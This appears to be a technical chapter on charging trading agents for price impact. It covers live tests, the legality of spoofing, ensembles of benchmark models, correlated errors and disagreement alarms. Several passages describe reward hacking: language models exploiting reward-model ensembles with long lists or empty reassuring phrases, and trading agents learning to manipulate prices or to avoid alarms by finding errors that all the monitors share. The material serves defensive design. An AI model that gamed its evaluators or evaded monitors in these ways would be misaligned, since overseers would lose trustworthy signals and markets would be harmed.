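Fifty basis points is about an hour's noise for a share with a daily standard deviation of 1.3%. At six one-hour periods a day, an experiment on one share would take more than 50 years. Running it on 100 similar shares at once would take about six months if their noise were independent. But shares tend to move together, so the designer would have to subtract the general market movement. That correction could hide part of the effect if the trades also moved the market index.

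Comparing random purchases with random sales would help more. If a sale lowers the price by as much as a purchase raises it, the difference between the arms is 2 basis points and each arm needs only 9,800 trades. The firm's position would also stay closer to zero on average. But the comparison measures the average size of the two effects, so it could miss a difference between buying and selling.

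Detecting price impact is easier than measuring it precisely enough to set a charge. With 39,200 trades in each arm, the 95% confidence interval around an estimate of 1 basis point would run from about 0.3 to 1.7. That interval is too wide to show whether the impact the benchmark model misses is small enough for the penalty weight to offset. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 basis points would take 500,000 trades in each arm.

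Larger orders have larger effects, but they don't necessarily make the experiment cheaper. Under the square-root law, an order four times as large has twice the impact, so the designer needs a quarter as many orders and trades the same total quantity. Large orders also take longer to fill, and prices vary more over longer periods. If an order moves the price by 10 basis points over a day and daily noise is 127 basis points, each arm needs about 2,500 trading days, so running both arms in one market would take about 20 years.

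The trades an agent is most likely to exploit are often the hardest to test. If the agent buys only when the order book is almost empty, a designer may have few chances a year to repeat the purchase. In a thin market, one test can also disturb prices for hours and distort the results of the next. Live trading can therefore check the model's average for small, common trades, but the designer still depends on the simulator for rare or very large ones.

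### The propriety of testing impact

A live test moves prices for people who never agreed to take part. Small orders probably do negligible harm to each person. The harm is harder to dismiss when a firm deliberately makes a large purchase in a thin market to see how far the price will move, especially if the firm also holds a contract that pays when the price rises.

The most defensible experiments randomise details of orders that the firm already wants to fill. For example, a firm that has decided to buy 1,000 shares could toss a coin to choose whether to buy them this hour or the next. The prices at the end of the first hour would show the impact of buying. The firm should hold no position tied to the price during the test and avoid periods when a reference price is being calculated. It should also limit order sizes and tell its compliance staff and the exchange its plans.

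Some strategies, such as spoofing, are unsuitable for live testing at any size. US law prohibits bidding or offering with the intent to cancel before execution, and a spoofing experiment would require doing that. Byrd suggests that an agent that learned to spoof by accident might not currently break this rule, because the rule depends on intent. But a designer who saw the strategy work in a simulator and then sent the same orders to a real exchange would find it much harder to call the spoofing accidental.

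## Using several benchmarks at once

Refitting fixes only the errors that someone has found. A designer can guard against the rest by combining the estimates of several benchmark models (an ensemble) into one charge. This works to the extent that the models are wrong about different trades.

### Four ways to combine the estimates

Suppose $m$ models measure displacements $\hat{I}_1, \dots, \hat{I}_m$ for the same trades. The designer can charge for the mean, the median, the largest, or the mean plus a multiple $k$ of the spread:

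$$\bar{I}, \qquad \text{median}_j\,\hat{I}_j, \qquad \max_j \hat{I}_j, \qquad \bar{I} + k \cdot \text{SD}(\hat{I}_j)$$

In the thin-hours example, the first model measured 1.2 cents a lot at all times, while the true figure was 1 cent in busy hours and 2 cents in thin ones. Add a second model, fitted to a record in which 90% of the trades come from thin hours, so that it measures 1.9 cents a lot. The mean of the two is 1.55. At the earlier weight of 125, a lot bought in thin hours adds 193.75 cents to the charge and 200 to the contract. After trading costs, the agent earns

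$$6.25q - 2.5q^2$$

which is largest at 1.25 lots and comes to about 4 cents, down from 250. If the designer charges for the larger estimate, each lot costs 237.5 cents and the agent buys nothing.

This protection makes honest traders pay a higher penalty. Someone who buys in busy hours to hedge (offset a risk held elsewhere) moves the price by 1.0 cent a lot but pays as if they had moved it by 1.9 cents. Using a small multiple of the spread between the estimates would be cheaper for this trader. The two estimates have a standard deviation of 0.35 cents, so $k = 0.15$ gives a measured displacement just above 1.6 cents, which is enough to stop the thin-hours trade. But the designer would need to know the true impact already to pick that value of $k$.

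With two models, the median is the same as the mean, so five models show the differences between the rules more clearly. Suppose each model either measures a push correctly or misses it completely. The table shows the share of the true displacement that each rule penalises.

| Models that miss the push | Mean | Median | Largest | Mean + 1 SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
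| 1 | 80% | 100% | 100% | 120% |
| 2 | 60% | 100% | 100% | 109% |
| 3 | 40% | 0% | 100% | 89% |
| 4 | 20% | 0% | 100% | 60% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At a weight 25% above the tied position, the push is profitable before trading costs when the share is below 80%. An agent therefore needs a trade that at least two of the five models miss if the penalty uses the mean, three if it uses the median, four if it uses the mean plus one standard deviation, and all five if it uses the largest.

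### The price of caution

The more protective rules overcharge on average even when the models are unbiased. If five models have independent, normally distributed errors with mean zero and standard deviation $s$, the mean and median of their estimates are right on average. The largest estimate is too high by 1.16$s$ on average, and the mean plus one standard deviation is too high by 0.84$s$. Adding models raises the average error of the largest estimate, which reaches 1.54$s$ with ten models. If $s$ is 2 cents and the weight is 125, taking the largest of five estimates adds about 290 cents to the average charge, even for an order that moved the price by only a cent.

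Some developers accept an overcharge of this kind. *MadEvolve* (2026), a system in which language models evolve trading strategies, deducts the full displacement at the end of each trade instead of the average displacement while the trade fills. Its developers estimate that the average is about half the full figure and say the overestimate is deliberate. (Under an exact square-root law the average would be two-thirds of the full figure, so the overcharge would be 50%.) They wanted to avoid overstating a strategy's profit, and for that purpose wrongly rejecting a strategy does little harm. An overcharge does more harm to a firm that needs to hedge if it deters the firm from doing so.

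Taking the mean of several benchmarks makes it harder for the agent to find an error it can exploit, although the mean is not a cautious rule. In the earlier example, the best of 100 strategies escaped the charge on 5 cents of displacement, but the penalty weight kept the push unprofitable only if no more than 4 cents escaped. If the designer averages five models with independent errors, the standard deviation of the error falls from 2 cents to 0.89 and the best strategy escapes the charge on only 2.2 cents, so the push is no longer profitable.

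### Errors that the models share

The calculation changes if the models tend to be wrong about the same trades. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, apply a standard formula to the average of $m$ estimates whose errors have an average correlation of $\rho$:

$$\text{error variance of the mean} = s^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{m}\right)$$

With ten models and $\rho = 0.6$, the average's variance is $0.64s^2$, so its standard deviation is 80% of a single model's. With an unlimited number of models it would still be 77%, but with just two models whose errors are independent it would be 71%.

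For the five models above, a correlation of 0.6 raises the understatement on the best of 100 strategies from 2.2 cents to 4.1 cents. This is slightly more than the penalty weight can offset, so pushing the price is profitable again.

The same formula gives the number of independent models that would be worth as much as the ensemble:

$$m_{\text{eff}} = \frac{m}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Ten models with a correlation of 0.6 are equivalent to about 1.6 independent models. Afrin and Shihab found that a panel of four reward models was equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56.

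Using models from different developers doesn't solve this. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine language models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, in 1,000 cases each labelled by 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. The first five were equivalent to 1.96, and adding more models with the same correlation could not raise the figure above 2.6. Better ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlation, even when they could use the correct answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more strongly correlated among accurate models, and among models that share a developer or a base architecture. If the same holds for benchmark models, a designer who picks the five best-fitting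 ones may be picking models that tend to make the same errors.

These correlations come from language models, and the correlations for models of price impact could be higher or lower. They may well be high for models fitted to the same trading record, since the same confounding affects all of them.

A designer can't detect a shared error by comparing the models. If all five measure a displacement of 12 cents, the true displacement may be 12 cents or 20, and the models' outputs are the same in both cases. Afrin and Shihab prove more generally that scores from inside an ensemble cannot identify an error common to all its members. The designer needs an outside measurement, such as the true displacement from a paired simulation.

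That measurement can mislead too, because paired runs are noisy. Suppose each model's error has a variance of 4 and any two errors have a covariance of 2.4, so their correlation is 0.6. Noise with a variance of 4 in the simulated displacement would affect every model's apparent error equally, raising the apparent variance to 8, the covariance to 6.4 and the correlation to 0.8. To correct for this, Afrin and Shihab take two outside measurements with independent noise, calculate the models' errors against each, and use the covariance between the two sets of errors. A trading designer would need to estimate each strategy's displacement from two separate batches of seeds. Afrin and Shihab confirmed the method only on artificial data, and their figure of 1.5 relies on a single learned judge, so it may overstate the shared error.

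### Ensembles of reward models

Correlation on ordinary data doesn't show what happens once an agent starts searching for errors. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) ran the earliest systematic test of this in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They followed Gao and colleagues' design, with a large gold reward model in place of human judgment, but trained five proxies on the same data with different random seeds. In one version they also made a quarter of the labels wrong to imitate disagreement between human raters. They then optimised a language model against the five proxies' mean score, their lowest score, or their mean minus a multiple of the variance. Using the lowest score corresponds to using the largest displacement across several benchmarks.

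Compared with a single proxy, using the ensembles to pick the best of up to 12,500 responses improved the final gold score by about 30% with clean labels and up to 75% with noisy ones. The gold score did not fall with either cautious rule, but it did fall when the ensemble used the mean and the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced the decline, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it. A single proxy needed a penalty 20 times as large to prevent the decline, which lowered performance.

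Coste and colleagues also tracked how much the five proxies disagreed during training. With noisy labels, the variance between their scores rose about 2.5-fold when the reward was the mean score, but only about 20% when the reward penalised variance. Training on the mean had evidently moved the language model towards responses that some proxies overrated and others did not. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) describes the same kind of exploitation in models trained to reason.

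Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less hopeful conclusion using labels from real people. They trained five language models from scratch with different seeds and fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size. The reward models had nearly the same accuracy on familiar data, but they diverged on responses that one of them had selected, especially if they had been fine-tuned from different language models.

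In a test on summarising online posts, summaries chosen with a single reward model beat the starting model's 85.3% of the time. The win rate was 87.3% for an ensemble whose members shared an original model and 90% for one whose members did not. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same preference data, so it may have missed some errors common to the smaller reward models.

Eisenstein and colleagues then found five bad habits that ensembles did not prevent. About 8% of the answers in the training data for a helpful assistant contained lists, but after reinforcement learning against the ensemble, roughly half of the assistant's answers did. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the source. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and dropped numbers. Each of these habits raised the score from every member of the ensemble. They suggest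 that the members disagree about cases near the boundary between good and bad, but can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction far from the training data. Benchmark models fitted to ordinary orders could also all err in the same direction when an agent buys into an almost empty book.

Newer work supports this mixed conclusion. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a language model on mathematics problems and rewarded it when evaluators judged its answers correct. With one evaluator, accuracy rose and later collapsed while the reward kept climbing. Averaging four evaluators from different model families smoothed the reward, but accuracy still collapsed. The model had found empty reassuring phrases that most of the evaluators accepted.

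In the version with one evaluator, showing it the correct answer on 1% of the problems largely prevented the collapse. A trading designer could similarly charge for the true displacement, measured by paired simulation, in a small share $p$ of episodes. The thin-hours example suggests that 1% would be far too little. The average charge per lot becomes $150 + 100p$ cents, so at 1% the agent buys 9.8 lots instead of 10 and earns 240 cents on average. It stops buying only when $p$ reaches one half. The designer could instead check 1% of episodes and deduct 100 times the missed charge in each. That makes the average charge exact, but the reward would vary so much between episodes that the agent might learn very slowly.

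Afrin and Shihab compared rules for combining five reward models, using each rule to pick the best of 32 answers to a mathematics problem. The mean picked a correct answer for 10.0% of problems, compared with 7.5% for the best single model. The minimum, an uncertainty penalty and a weighting based on correlations all reached 10.8%. None of these differences from the mean was statistically clear, but with only 120 test problems and very few correct answers, the study could have missed a useful difference. Eisenstein and colleagues also found little difference between rules. The choice of models probably matters more than the rule for combining them.

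### Making the models differ

Changing the random seed is the easiest way to create another model, but it leaves nearly every source of error in place. Sharing part of a network has a similar effect. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026), a study of learned simulators for robots, examined an ensemble of five output layers on one network. Replacing it with five separately trained networks made the spread between members about twice as good a guide to the size of the error. However, the separate networks had 3.5 times as many parameters, and when the sizes were matched, the gain was not statistically significant. The study also notes that spread can at most show uncertainty about a model's parameters, so it may not reveal an error in the form that all the members share.

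Splitting one trading record into five parts and fitting a model to each doesn't help much. The models' sampling errors become independent, but each model has only a fifth of the data, so in a simple regression the average of their predictions is about as noisy as the prediction of one model fitted to everything. All five models also have the same confounding. Records whose faults have different causes work better. One model could learn from the firm's own metaorders, which are confounded, another from randomised live trades, which are noisy, and a third from simulated markets.

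Including different impact forms helps when the data don't show which is correct. For example, Hey and colleagues could barely distinguish decay times of 0.2 and 2 days, and using the wrong one gives the agent a timing exploit. Including both models in the ensemble and charging for the larger displacement prevents both exploits. However, if the shorter time is correct, an honest purchase made half a day before settlement is charged about three times what it should be.

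Models can also agree on common trades and differ on rare ones. *Trading in the Sunshine or in the Shade* (2026) uses a propagator model, which adds up the fading effects of past trades. When a trader buys at a constant rate, the model produces a price path much like the square-root law. When the trader buys faster at the start, impact peaks earlier and the path changes shape. A designer who compared the two models only on steady orders might discard one as redundant, even though they could give different penalties for the uneven orders an agent might choose.

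The simplest way to vary a simulator is to change its settings. *Tail-Safe Hedging* (2025) tests trading agents in ABIDES while varying how strong price impact is and how quickly it fades, but every version has the same kinds of trader. *Agent-based Liquidity Risk Modelling for Financial Markets* (2025) offers a separately built simulator based on Hang Seng index futures. In a test that sold a metaorder of 3,000 in pieces every ten seconds for five minutes, the simulator produced price impact consistent with the square-root law, although it wasn't programmed to do so.

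Zhang and Yu (2026), in *An Interactive Simulation Framework by Ensemble Imitation Learning Agents*, replace hand-written traders with learned ones. They divided minute-by-minute data on a Nasdaq-100 fund from 2019 to 2024 into rising, falling and sideways periods, and trained ten neural networks to imitate traders suited to different periods. The ten behave differently, and one never trades. Another network weighs their actions and sets the next price. An agent trained in this market was tested on 12 unseen periods, and its worst peak-to-trough loss averaged 5.0%, compared with 9.1% for holding the fund. A designer could train different groups of imitators to produce several markets, and fit one benchmark model to each.

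That family would add variety, but its estimates of price impact need checking first. Zhang and Yu labelled "buy" as an imitator's correct action when the price was about to rise, then trained the price-setting network to reproduce historical prices from the imitators' actions. The network could therefore learn a link between purchases and price rises that exists because the buyers forecast well, which is confounding again. The test measured the agent's returns and losses but didn't check whether the simulated price responds to an order as a real one would. The simulated market also has no order book and only one asset, so it can't represent spoofing or cross-impact.

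Separate inputs protect against an agent that shifts the estimates themselves. Suppose five models put the no-agent price at 98, 99, 100, 101 and 102 cents, so the median is 100. If the agent pushes the lowest estimate above all the others, the median rises only to 101, and if it does the same with the two lowest, the median rises to 102. To raise the median without limit, the agent must control three estimates. Trading a single related share may be enough to do this if three of the models use that share as an input, so the designer should count the number of separate inputs rather than the number of models.

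The median of several estimates is sometimes easier to manipulate than the mean. In the earlier example, a 5-cent push to one related asset saved the agent 400 cents in charges and cost 200. Suppose instead that five models start with equal estimates and each uses a different related asset, with the same costs. Under the median, the agent's best strategy is to move three assets by 1.67 cents each, for a net gain of 67 cents. Under the mean, it is to move all five by 1 cent each, for a net gain of 40 cents. The median is harder to manipulate if one input is almost free to move, as sentiment might be for an agent that can publish posts, because raising a single estimate by 50 cents lifts the mean by 10 cents and leaves the median unchanged.

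The best inputs are ones that a single trade can't easily move. If an index averages 100 equally weighted shares, an agent trading one of them has to move its price by 100 cents to move the index by 1 cent. The agent's trades can't change official statistics or weather records at all. But all these inputs usually contain less information about where a particular price would have gone, so a model that relies on them will have larger prediction errors.

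### Holding an order when the models disagree

The designer can also use disagreement between the models in an ensemble to detect errors. If one model estimates 2 cents of displacement for a proposed order and another estimates 20, at least one is badly wrong, and the trading system can hold the order until someone reviews it.

The signal covers only errors that the models don't share. Afrin and Shihab show that if the models have no constant differences between them, the expected variance between their estimates is

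$$s^2\,\frac{m-1}{m}\,(1-\rho)$$

For five models with $s$ at 2 cents, raising the correlation from 0 to 0.6 cuts the expected variance of their estimates around the mean from 3.2 to 1.28. Over the same range, the error variance of the mean itself rises from 0.8 to 2.72. The models therefore disagree less as their average becomes less reliable. Agreement can also make an answer seem more certain than it is. In Kohli's test, all nine models gave the same answer in 319 cases and were right in 90.9% of them. Had they erred independently, the figure would have been about 99.99%.

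Models can also disagree when no one is manipulating the price. The two models in the thin-hours example differ by 0.7 cents a lot at every hour, or 7 cents for a ten-lot trade, so an alarm set at 5 cents would stop a ten-lot hedge in busy hours as well as the ten-lot manipulation. Real models will probably disagree most when the book is thin or news has just arrived, which is often when honest traders most need to hedge.

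Suppose a firm sends 10,000 orders a day, of which 10 are manipulative. The alarm catches 6 of those and stops 2% of the rest, or about 200. Only one in 34 held orders is manipulative, and reviewing them all at five minutes each takes 17 hours of staff time. Delay also exposes traders to price changes, and a hedger keeps carrying the risk the order was meant to remove. If the price has an hourly standard deviation of 50 basis points, its standard deviation over ten minutes is about 20 basis points, or $2,000 on an order of $1 million.

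The firm can avoid most of these false alarms by reviewing only orders from agents with a large tied position, since these agents have the most to gain from moving the price. If they send 500 of the 10,000 orders, including all the manipulative ones, the alarm stops about 10 honest orders and 6 manipulative ones. To do this, the firm must know each agent's positions, including contracts held elsewhere in the business.

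During training, the designer can send flagged trades to paired simulation instead of a human reviewer, and add any with a large impact gap to the data for the next refit. But disagreement may be a poor guide to where the errors are. Afrin and Shihab report that Gleave and Irving (2022) used it to choose new training examples for language reward models and did no better than random selection.

An agent will also adapt to the alarm if held orders lower its reward. It then has a reason to avoid trades on which the models disagree and to look for trades whose effect on the price they all understate. There would be fewer alarms as training went on whether the agent had stopped manipulating the price or had found an error that all the models share. To find out which happened, the designer has to run paired simulations on a random sample of the orders that raised no alarm.
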